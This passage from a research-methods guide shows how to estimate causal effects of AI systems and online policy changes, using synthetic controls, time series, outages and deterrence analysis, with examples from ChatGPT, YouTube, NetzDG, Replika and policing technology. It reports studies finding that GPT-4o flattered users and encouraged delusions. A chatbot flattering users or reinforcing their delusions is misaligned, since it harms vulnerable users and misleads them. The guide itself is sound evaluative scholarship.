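The units in a synthetic control can be words as well as places. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues used words in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they extended in 2026 with more recent podcasts. They asked OpenAI's models to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions. "Delve" had the highest score. In the extended study, they tracked the monthly share of podcast episodes containing each word, using 824,634 episodes in which people appeared to be speaking without a script.

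For "delve", the donors were 100 words with similar histories over the six years before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The p-value was 1 in 101, the lowest possible with 100 donors. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, "delve" was 15% less common than its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then many people saw the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less.

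Words other than "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly. The researchers also ran the analysis with 28 pretend release dates, each more than 18 months before the real one. The average change in growth for the 36 words was close to zero on those dates, which counts against the possibility that ChatGPT merely copied words that were already spreading.

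The riskiest assumption is that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each word they studied, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They also kept only words that the models neither overused nor avoided. This screening is incomplete because "gpu" and "python", which the study lists among words that became more common as interest in AI grew, scored near the middle of the range. Donors like these would raise the synthetic control and make the effect on "delve" look too small, while a donor such as "vaccine", which became less common as the pandemic faded, would make it look too large.

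The general pattern held when both screening rules were dropped and when the pool was cut to ten donors, although the smallest possible p-value with ten donors was 1 in 11. Treating each donor in turn as the affected word can reveal a single donor that ChatGPT affected, but it cannot reveal a shift that all the donors shared, because the test compares them only with one another.

By a rough calculation, if ChatGPT had made the donor words 5% more common, the true rise in "delve" would be 51% (1.44 × 1.05), and if it had made them 5% less common, the true rise would be 37%. For the true rise to be zero, ChatGPT would have had to make the donor words 31% less common. That is hard to believe, because ChatGPT uses those words about as often as people do. The conclusion that ChatGPT changed how people speak therefore looks sound, but the size of the change is less certain.

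An experiment with 496 people supports the explanation. Each person played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words within minutes, but not whether they keep them for months.

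### When a model launches everywhere on one day

OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world at once, on 30 November 2022, and companies now routinely replace one model with another for all their users. This leaves few unaffected places, and they are usually unlike the rest. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) used three methods on the same quarterly GitHub data to compare 120 countries that had ChatGPT from the start with 27 that did not. The table gives the estimated effect of ChatGPT per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets.

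| Outcome | Baseline | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 (147) | +595 (437) | +646 (146) |
| Projects | 1,098 | +1,657 (342) | +465 (621) | +205 (134) |
| Developers | 527 | +579 (109) | +14 (204) | +52 (46) |

Difference-in-differences implies that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers, which is not credible so soon after its launch. Countries with ChatGPT probably already had more developers and were adding more each quarter. Synthetic difference-in-differences compares them with countries without ChatGPT, giving more weight to those whose earlier trends were most similar. This removes about nine-tenths of the estimated effect on developers and projects, and only the effect on code uploads remains statistically significant.

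Even that estimate is hard to accept. It amounts to an 87% increase, whereas Bonabi and colleagues estimated that Italian developers' output fell by only 6.4% during the ban. The two figures measure different things, but they should not differ by a factor of more than ten. No set of weights can remove a shock that struck mainly the countries without access. For example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and many Russian programmers emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The timing is also unclear. Quispe and Grijalba describe 13 quarters of data but report 2,352 observations for 147 countries, which would be 16 quarters per country. They also count the last quarter of 2022 as affected, although ChatGPT was available for only one month of it.

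When no suitable countries remain, researchers can compare things the model affected more with things it affected less within one country, as Yakura and colleagues did with words. This measures only the difference between them. If a new model raises output by 10% in occupations that use it heavily and by 4% in those that use it a little, the comparison gives about 6%. If the model also changes something for everyone equally, such as the tone of national news, the comparison does not detect that change.

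## Use sudden policy changes, bans and outages

When a setting changes for everyone on one day, researchers can still compare the same people or places before and after the change. The comparison is fair only if the reason for the timing is unrelated to the outcome's existing trend. A broken cable or a foreign regulator's order can meet that condition, but a company's own decision often doesn't, because companies tend to act after a scandal or a spike in the outcome.

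A hypothetical chatbot company receives about 40 complaints of harm a week. A newspaper reports a user's death, complaints jump to 90, and the company tightens its refusal threshold. Over the next three weeks complaints fall to 60, 45 and 40. The company can truthfully report a 56% fall even if the new threshold did nothing and complaints fell because public attention faded. This is regression to the mean again, except that the bad moment determines when the change happens instead of where. An analyst can check for it by looking at earlier spikes when the company changed nothing. If complaints usually returned to 40 within three weeks, the fall is no evidence that the threshold worked.

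Policy changes timed to planned events cause a similar problem. Meta timed its emergency changes to the 2020 election, when misinformation would probably have risen and fallen anyway.

### Interrupted time series

A simple before-and-after comparison ignores any trend that was already under way. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend past the change and measures how far the outcome departs from it:

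Y(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × after × (*t* − *t*₀) + error

Here *t* is the week, *t*₀ is the week of the change, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is *b*, the sudden jump or drop in level is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

In this invented example, a platform changes its ranking rule at the start of week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
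|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of a type of video | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 87 | 82 | 77 | 72 |
| Earlier trend, extended | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −8 | −11 | −14 |

The level changes by −5 and the slope by −3 a week. After the change, sharing averages 9.5 below its earlier trend. Comparing the two four-week averages (97 and 79.5) gives a larger drop of 17.5, because sharing was already falling.

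An analyst who leaves out *b*, the earlier trend, can find an effect where none exists. If the rule had done nothing, sharing would have followed the second row. A model without *b*, fitted to that row, would estimate a flat 97 for weeks 1–4, followed by a drop of 5 and a new slope of −2 a week.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. The second assumption gets harder to defend as the period gets longer. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that, over a long window, posts in communities where people ask factual questions rose by 24% relative to control communities, although most people would expect ChatGPT to reduce them. But Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and launched AI summaries in its search results that May, and software may have written some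 of the posts. Subtracting a placebo estimate cut the rise to about 13%. The researchers reasonably declined to attribute the increase to ChatGPT.

### YouTube's 2019 change to recommendations

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, but leave them on the site. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, tested whether people then shared fewer of these videos on other platforms. They collected YouTube links from about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts between October 2018 and May 2019. YouTube did not disclose which videos it had stopped recommending, so the researchers studied three groups of videos that probably included some of them, and compared these with mainstream news videos.

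| Videos counted | Share of YouTube links on Twitter, before and after | Share of YouTube links on Reddit, before and after | Result of the time-series model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that a classifier labelled as conspiracy content | 0.182%, 0.144% | 0.148%, 0.087% | Falling trend on both sites |
| Videos from 80 channels that specialise in conspiracies | 0.206%, 0.266% | 0.191%, 0.201% | No change in trend; about 16% jump on Reddit |
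| Videos from 69 politically extreme channels | 0.134%, 0.127% | 0.341%, 0.276% | Falling trend on both sites |
| Videos from 65 mainstream news channels | 0.210%, 0.307% | 0.441%, 0.526% | Rising trend on both sites; jump on Reddit |

In the model, sharing of the labelled conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% each day after the announcement, and sharing of the extreme channels' videos by about 0.3%. The comparison with news suggests that people had not simply lost interest in sharing YouTube videos. But news is an imperfect control, because YouTube may have recommended more of it in place of the videos it dropped.

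Whether sharing of conspiracy videos fell depends on which videos are counted. It fell for a list compiled by Marc Faddoul and colleagues, but not for videos from conspiracy channels. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the channels may have switched to milder videos, or that YouTube recommended their milder videos instead. The difference could also come from how the list was built. Faddoul and colleagues drew it from the videos that YouTube recommended most often between October 2018 and February 2020. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could join the list, and people share old videos less as time passes. Sharing of the listed videos would then fall even if people had moved on to newer conspiracy videos. The selection of the channels' videos did not depend on recommendations in this way.

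The model also has no term for the trend before the announcement (*b* above), although it accounts for the total number of YouTube links and for the previous day's sharing. Buntain and colleagues cite research suggesting that interest in far-right YouTube videos peaked in 2017. If sharing was already falling by late 2018, the model would attribute some of that fall to YouTube's decision.

The timing of YouTube's change fits the decline in sharing of conspiracy videos better than the decline in sharing of the extreme channels' videos. YouTube introduced the change gradually, and both recommendations and sharing of conspiracy videos had fallen markedly by April. Recommendations of the extreme channels fell from 7.8% of one sample to 0.4% after 15 February, but sharing of their videos declined only in mid-May. The change may have taken three months to affect sharing, but the decline could also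 have had other causes, such as YouTube's preparations for a ban on white supremacist videos that it announced in June.

On 1 February, a week after the announcement, YouTube also removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new videos. The share of tweets linking to YouTube dropped sharply. Buntain and colleagues partly accounted for this by measuring each group as a share of YouTube links, but if news organisations relied on the feature less than small channels did, removing it would still have raised their share on Twitter. The Reddit results don't have this problem. The study gives good reason to think people shared the listed videos less, but only weak evidence that they shared less conspiracy content.

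### Comparing places by earlier exposure

A national change leaves no unaffected region to compare against, but it may affect some places more than others. Researchers can measure how exposed each place was before the change and test whether the outcome changed more in the most exposed places. Like comparing occupations that use a new model more or less heavily, this method misses any effect that all the places share.

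Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), for example, threatened large social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove hateful posts that users reported. It became law in October 2017, and the fines applied from 1 January 2018. The government acted because online hate had surged when more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably have shown a fall even without the law.

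*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) first compared Twitter users, using software that scores a tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1. After the law, the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19% of the average among users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter, relative to other users. It fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD).

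The smaller figure is more trustworthy. Choosing people because their tweets before the law were toxic guarantees some regression to the mean, since a few angry tweets can put an ordinary user in the top quarter. This does not show up in the event-study plot. If the researchers choose users by their average over the whole earlier period, luck inflates every earlier quarter, and the line looks flat until it drops when the law begins. Following the AfD is a more stable characteristic. Twitter's archive contains only the tweets that nobody deleted, so both estimates combine the removal of toxic tweets with any drop in how many people wrote.

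To study violence, the researchers combined records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019 with the home towns of 34,389 people who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page. They estimated

incidents(*i*, *t*) = θ × exposure(*i*) × after(*t*) + town(*i*) + quarter(*t*) + error

where exposure is the number of AfD Facebook followers per head in town *i*. This is a two-way fixed effects regression in which towns differ in their degree of exposure instead of their launch date. They report that θ amounts to a 1% fall in incidents for each standard deviation of exposure.

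That 1% probably understates their own estimate. The model uses a transformation of the number of incidents that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but allows zeros, so a coefficient of −0.009 means a fall of about 1% only where incidents are common. At least six in seven of the town-quarters had none. Relative to the transformed number's average before the law, 0.12, the fall is about 7.5%. The larger figure also weakens the researchers' argument that the size of the effect is plausible. They compare their 1% with earlier research in which one standard deviation more AfD Facebook users was associated with a 10% higher chance of an incident. A 7.5% fall would remove three-quarters of that association, which is a lot to expect from a 5% fall in toxicity.

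The design assumes that, without the law, incidents would have followed parallel trends in towns with many and few AfD Facebook followers. In support of this, the gap between the towns was stable from early 2016 until the law, even though incidents nationally had fallen from their peak. The result also held after controlling for the number of refugees, internet access and party votes. Towns with more AfD *voters* had relatively more incidents after the law, so a general calming of right-wing areas cannot explain the fall.

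But the federal election of September 2017 is a problem because it came just before the law. The AfD's online campaign would have reached its Facebook followers most directly, so the end of the campaign could have reduced incidents in the same towns. Controlling for votes does not rule this out. The stable gap in 2016, when there was no federal campaign, is evidence against this explanation. But the fall began in the last quarter of 2017, before any company could be fined. Companies may have prepared early, but the timing fits the end of the campaign as well as it fits the law.

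As a separate check, the researchers built a synthetic Germany from 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 violent hate crimes a year. This estimate includes effects common to all German towns, but also the effects of anything else that changed only in Germany. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), two of the researchers describe the law's effects online and offline as "instant". The evidence that hate crimes fell in the most exposed towns is stronger than the evidence that the law was the only cause.

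The study offers some evidence on how the law might have worked. The law's estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, which suggests that moderation made attacks harder to organise. But the researchers could count the perpetrators in only 9% of incidents. A national survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees.

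### Outages as experiments

Technical faults have better timing than laws for this kind of test, because they don't happen in response to a rise in hatred. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) used outages to study the link between Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook became more common, attacks increased more in towns with heavy social media use than in similar towns without it. Facebook might have caused this, but a crime in the news could also have prompted both the posts and the attacks. Some posts may also have been reactions to attacks, as Fortune (2018) noted in its report on an early version of the paper.

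An outage separates these explanations because attacks driven by news should still rise in a town that has lost its internet connection, while attacks driven by Facebook should not. In a draft with the same title, Müller and Schwarz (2019) reported that outages "fully undo the correlation" between social media and hate crime.

An outage also cuts off a whole town, so its effect includes spillovers between neighbours, as in an experiment on clusters. But a local internet failure also cuts off messaging, online news and perhaps the means of reporting an incident. If a storm caused the failure, the weather may have kept attackers at home. Failures of Facebook itself are rarer, but they avoid most of these problems because the rest of the internet keeps working.

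The number of incidents during local outages is also likely to be small. The Migration Data Portal's summary of the project gives about 3,300 incidents and 300 major internet disruptions. If those incidents were spread evenly over two years and 4,500 municipalities, the chance of one in a given town and week would be about 0.7%. Even if outages had no effect, 300 week-long outages would then coincide with only about two incidents on average, with a one-in-eight chance of coinciding with none. The 300 outages therefore provide much less information than their number suggests, though the evidence would be stronger if they happened in towns with many more attacks than average.

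The outages can be used to estimate the effect of access to Facebook over a short period. They don't provide direct evidence of the effect of a particular ranking rule, or of what happens in a town that goes without Facebook for years.

### Dating updates to chatbots

AI companies regularly replace the model behind a chatbot, and some users say this harms them. The table applies the timing test to the best-known cases. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, compiled the dates for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. The dates for Replika, an app that gives users an AI companion, often a romantic one, come from De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

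| Date | Change | What set the date | Problem for a before-and-after study |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika's companions stop erotic role-play worldwide | An order from Italy's data protection authority on 3 February | The company may have adjusted its filters several times |
| April 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o, then withdraws the update | The update followed OpenAI's schedule; excessive flattery prompted the withdrawal | The flattering version was live only briefly |
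| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | A product launch | OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT starts switching some emotional conversations to another model | A safety measure | OpenAI described it on 2 September and an executive confirmed it on 27 September, so the exact start is unclear |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A product decision, announced two weeks earlier | Users could react in advance, and the next day was Valentine's Day |

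The original April update is a better natural experiment than its withdrawal. The update's timing probably had nothing to do with users' wellbeing, whereas OpenAI withdrew it because of the behaviour an analyst would want to study. The launch of GPT-5 is also well timed for a study, but OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, so there was only a short period when nobody could choose the older model.

The same change can be a better test of its effect on some outcomes than on others. The Italian regulator acted because of risks to minors and vulnerable people, not because American users' moods were changing, so Replika's update is a reasonable test of its effect on their mental health. It is a much worse test of its effect on complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that these complaints peaked in app reviews in December 2022, after the app introduced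 more erotic features. Hostile media coverage followed, then the restriction, and complaints fell. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the restriction, although removing sexual content is an obvious way to reduce such complaints.

### What changed in the chatbot

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted conversations, each run five times. Software scored the replies from 1 to 10. Empathy averaged between 8.7 and 8.8 for all three models. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3.

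These tests do not establish what people experienced in ChatGPT. Keeman and Keeman reached the models through developer access (the API), used their own system prompt, and tested the smallest GPT-5 model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that this kind of access can be misleading. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. Through developer access, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, as in the app. When they repeated a test on the same developer version two months later, the behaviour had reversed. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5.

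Both studies measured what the chatbot writes, which is the first link in the causal chain. Showing an effect on users' wellbeing requires evidence about users.

### What studies of users' posts measure

Most evidence about users comes from their online posts. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, daily negative posts rose from about 23 to 141, and daily positive posts from 24 to 60. The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, so a seasonal effect such as Valentine's Day does not explain the rise. The proportion also fell by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so not every update provoked this reaction.

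This is strong evidence that the change upset people who posted. The evidence on mental health is weaker. The share of posts mentioning it rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from about 4 posts before the update to 63 after it. Moderators had begun posting links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have encouraged people to discuss the subject. The number of posts per day also rose sharply, and people joining the discussion because they were upset could raise the proportion of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had changed.

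The studies of ChatGPT are much larger but have similar limits. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using the chatbot as a therapist, or growing attached to it, began rising steadily almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The researchers fitted a line that could change slope only on the dates of twelve major model releases, so it would have placed the change at a release even if a new feature or a news story had caused the rise. Google's AI summaries also arrived in May 2024 and may have changed who visited Reddit.

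The measure is also a proportion, so it can rise when posts on other subjects disappear. If 5 posts in 100 are about attachment and 20 posts about login problems stop appearing, the proportion rises from 5% to 6.25% with no increase in posts about attachment. Posts about basic use did decline over the period. Dai and colleagues describe their method as a simplified interrupted time series and do not claim that it establishes causes. They stress that posts reflect what people find worth posting. As people get used to a product, they may stop writing about uses that remain common.

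A long-term trend can be larger than the effect of an individual release. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared posts before and after releases by several companies. They found a backlash to GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1. But the proportion of negative posts about OpenAI rose by 0.116 percentage points a week over the three years studied. With eight weeks on each side of a release, that trend would add about 0.9 points (0.116 × 8). On average, the proportion fell by 0.5 points after OpenAI's releases, so subtracting the trend would make the estimated fall larger.

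Sampling can also create an apparent change. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) used an interrupted time series to study posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, before and after the launch of GPT-5. Reddit limits each search to 1,000 posts, so they collected the highest-rated posts and the newest ones, then added others by tracing users. They did this between October and December 2025, so the newest posts probably all dated from after the launch, while many of the earlier ones were in the sample because they were popular. A change in tone after the launch could therefore come partly from how the posts were selected. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o shows why people campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but not how many users missed it.

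### What a claim about wellbeing would need

To show that retiring GPT-4o made its users lonelier, researchers would need to measure loneliness in the same people before and after, whether or not those people post about it. They would also need OpenAI's records or donated chat histories to see which model each person used and how much. Finally, they would need a comparison group that kept its model, such as users of another chatbot. The best comparison would be a holdout group for whom OpenAI delayed the retirement by a few months.

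Harm confined to a few heavy users barely changes the average, so researchers have to identify those users before the change. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 people in a survey treat GPT-4o as a companion, and losing it raises their loneliness by half a standard deviation. The standard error among those 40 would be about 0.16 standard deviations, so the effect would be detectable. If researchers asked about attachment to the model only afterwards, the people who suffered most would be the most likely to report it.

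Two weeks' notice is too short to recruit such a group and establish how its members usually feel, so the survey would have to be running already. It should also record how the chatbot behaves. After the September 2025 change, ChatGPT answered some of the most emotional messages with another model, so a researcher who knew only the launch and retirement dates would have wrongly counted that autumn as a period of ordinary access to GPT-4o.

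Replika's partial reversal offered another possible comparison. In March 2023 the company let users restore the old version, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined in the first days of February, so researchers could have used sign-up dates and a wellbeing survey to compare the two groups. But the comparison would have covered only people who had known their companion for a few weeks, while the users who described losing a partner had often been attached for much longer.

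## Measure deterrence and displacement

Posts about losing a Replika companion came only from users who chose to write them. Records of misconduct have a larger gap, because they don't show when someone decided against an act. A system that deters people by catching more of them also adds to the records its owners hoped to reduce.

Suppose people attempt 1,000 frauds a month and a detection system catches 20% of them, which gives 200 records. The company installs a detector that catches 30%. People learn about it and attempts fall to 800, but the number of records rises to 240. Because the detection rate rose by half, attempts would have to fall by more than a third for the number of records to fall.

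Refusal logs and moderation counts follow the same arithmetic, and they also include mistakes. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. A stricter threshold catches more of the harmful requests, but it also raises the share of harmless requests refused from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds 1,000 mistaken refusals, so the log would grow even if the harmful requests stopped altogether.

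### Find a count that the system does not affect

Economists have studied this problem with police DNA databases, which also both catch and deter people. Doleac (2012) found that American violent offenders with DNA on file were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without it. But crime rates, which include offences that the police never solve, fell as the databases grew, especially for offences such as murder and vehicle theft where officers often collect DNA, so looking only at returns to prison would have made the databases seem to encourage crime.

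In May 2005, Denmark began adding anyone charged with a fairly serious offence to its DNA database, and within months an offender's chance of registration rose from 4% to almost 40%. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, compared people charged before and after the change. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were short-staffed and slow to apply the new rules. They estimate that registration cut the chance of a new charge within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

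To separate deterrence from detection, they used the time a laboratory needs to process a sample, usually up to four weeks. If the police charge someone sooner than that, the database cannot have helped them. The invented figures below apply this method to the fraud example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offences (unknown to the analyst) | 1,000 | 800 |
| Fast charges | 150 | 120 |
| Slow charges | 50 | 120 |
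| All charges | 200 | 240 |

Fast charges fell by a fifth, so offences probably did too. The ratio of all charges to fast charges rose from 1.33 to 2, so the overall chance of being caught rose by half. Both estimates are valid if the police are as good at catching people quickly as they were before.

Anker and colleagues conclude that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by 2.7% over three years. At that rate, recorded crime falls when detection improves, because offences drop faster than detection rises. In the fraud example, attempts fall by only about 0.55% for each 1% rise in detection, so recorded fraud rises. A rise in recorded fraud therefore cannot show that deterrence failed, and a fall can mean that the detector has got worse.

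A chatbot company could get a count like the fast charges by grading a random sample of all conversations, including those it did not flag, against a fixed standard. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the company would need to sample about 350,000 requests before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in the harmful share. It would probably need an AI grader, and it would have to use the same version throughout.

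### Deterrence, incapacitation and displacement

Deterrence means people refrain from an act because they expect the system to detect, refuse or punish it. Incapacitation means they can't commit it, usually because they are in prison. Suspending an account incapacitates its owner on that platform. Displacement means the act moves to another place, time, method or AI system. All of these lower the number of acts in the place or system where the setting changed, so a fall in that number doesn't show which one occurred.

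| | Neighbouring areas or systems | When the fall begins | Does it require people to know about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No rise, and sometimes a fall | When people hear about the system, possibly before any arrest | Yes |
| Incapacitation | A fall, if the same people offended there | As arrests or bans build up | No |
| Displacement | A rise | When people hear about the system or meet it | Yes |

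Timing can help separate deterrence from incapacitation, but only alongside an estimate of how crime would have changed without the policy. In 1982, Californian voters approved Proposition 8, which lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. Longer sentences add no incapacitation at first, because the offenders would have been in prison that year anyway. The National Academies' *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration* describes how Kessler and Levitt used this to attribute a 4% fall in crime in the first year to deterrence. The fall reached 20% after five to seven years, but by then it included incapacitation. Webster and colleagues objected that Kessler and Levitt had used data from alternate years only. With every year included, crime was already falling before the vote and kept falling at the same rate. Levitt replied that crimes covered by the law had fallen relative to other crimes,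 and that the rest of the country showed no such pattern.

Deterrence also depends on what people believe. A research review by the consultancy NSI (2024) notes that people's behaviour follows the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the real one. Researchers should therefore ask people whether they know about the system and how likely they think it is to catch them. If nobody has heard of a new detector, any early fall in offences must have another cause. But awareness does not guarantee an effect. Hjalmarsson found that when young American men reached the age at which adult courts would try them, their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they reported committing less crime.

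The number of arrests limits how much of the fall in murders incapacitation could explain. London's police made 1,135 arrests with facial recognition in 2025, and murders fell by 12. If incapacitation explained the whole fall, about one in 95 of the people arrested would have gone on to kill someone that year. London had 97 murders in a population that Biometric Update puts at 9 million, so the people arrested would have to be about a thousand times as likely to kill as the average Londoner. A few wanted men may be, but theft was the most common reason for these arrests.

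To detect displacement, an analyst needs crime figures for nearby places and for places too far away for offenders to move to. The monthly offence counts below are invented.

| | Before the cameras | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with cameras | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Neighbouring town | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Distant town | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Of the 10 offences that left the first town, 5 moved next door, so the cameras prevented 5. An analyst who used the neighbouring town as the comparison group would report a fall of 15. If offenders did not know where the cameras ended, they might also avoid the neighbouring town, and the comparison would understate the effect.

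### Facial recognition in American cities

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a summary by the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, describes a study of 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. The researchers used differences in when police forces adopted facial recognition to estimate its effect on violent crime. They found that it helped to reduce felony violence and homicide, with larger reductions in cities that adopted it earlier. Homicide is a good outcome to measure in such a study because the police record most killings whatever software they use.

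The researchers used a regression with multiway fixed effects, an extension of the two-way method, so the staggered-adoption error could affect their estimates. The error probably did not create the result, because it understates a benefit that grows over time and exaggerates only one that fades.

The cities' choice of when to adopt is a bigger problem. A force that buys facial recognition may be richer or better run, and may buy cameras and hire detectives in the same years. One that buys it after a spike in killings will see some decline anyway, through regression to the mean. The researchers report that their tests supported parallel trends, which makes a long-standing difference in trends less likely. But those tests cannot rule out the effect of something else the city introduced at the same time. The larger falls among early adopters could mean that the benefits grow over time, or that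 early adopters were different kinds of cities.

The evidence on who gets arrested is also mixed. The 268-city study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. They matched cities on recorded characteristics, but unlike a study that follows cities over time, a single-year comparison cannot remove permanent, unrecorded differences between them.

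Bans on facial recognition give another test, because city councils usually pass them out of concern for privacy and bias, not in response to a change in crime. In the undergraduate thesis *Facing the Facts*, Taliaferro (2025) compared eight Massachusetts cities that banned police use between 2019 and 2021 with the state's other towns. Of twelve crime measures, only property damage changed noticeably, rising by 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month (95% interval −0.7 to 9.2). Taliaferro counts this as significant at the looser 10% level, but with twelve measures, chance alone would produce about one such result.

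Taliaferro also points out that offenders might move into cities with bans, which would make the bans look more harmful than they were. The lack of a clear rise in crime is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that the bans did not increase crime. But the bans may have changed very little. Records that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained show requests to the state's facial recognition service from only four of the eight cities. Boston said that it had never used the technology, although its detectives had. Criminals who did not know that the police used facial recognition would not have been deterred by it, so a ban would not have removed a deterrent for them.

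### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

Gunshot detection in Chicago shows how a system can improve police records without reducing crime. Microphones around the city picked up loud bangs, and software and human reviewers decided which were gunfire and alerted the police. The system covered about 3 square miles in 2012 and about 136 by 2018. Researchers built a synthetic control for the districts that got the sensors and used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to avoid the staggered-adoption error. They found that police recovered about 11% more guns in those districts, but fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings and other serious gun crimes did not change significantly.

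Gun recoveries depend on where officers go and how hard they look, so a rise can mean better policing, more guns or more officers. Deaths depend much less on police activity. The sensors were hidden, so people had little reason to fear them at any particular corner, and the police arrived only after somebody had fired.

The study could have missed a modest benefit. From February 2017 to the end of 2019, 1,268 of the city's 1,578 fatal shootings happened in areas that eventually got sensors, leaving 310 elsewhere for comparison. By a rough calculation, chance alone gives any estimated change in deaths a margin of error of at least 13% in either direction. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, named after the company that supplied the sensors, says that many studies in the wider research have margins too wide to rule out small benefits.

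Calls to the police about gunfire are a worse outcome to measure, because the sensors may change who calls. In Kansas City, Piza and colleagues (2023) found 22% fewer such calls on streets with sensors than on comparable streets, but no change in shootings, gun assaults or armed robberies. Residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the police already knew.

The alerts also took up police time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used the same rollout to study other emergency calls. They found that dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and arrests became less likely. After Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, police responded to the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster on average in areas that had had sensors, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*.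 That is only a before-and-after comparison, but it fits the earlier finding. A study that counted only gun crime would have missed these effects on people who called about something else.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many AI systems act when a score crosses a threshold, which gives researchers a natural experiment. If a platform deletes comments that score 0.9 or higher, someone whose comment scores 0.901 and someone whose comment scores 0.899 differ mainly in whether the platform deleted their comment. Regression discontinuity compares people just above the threshold with people just below it.

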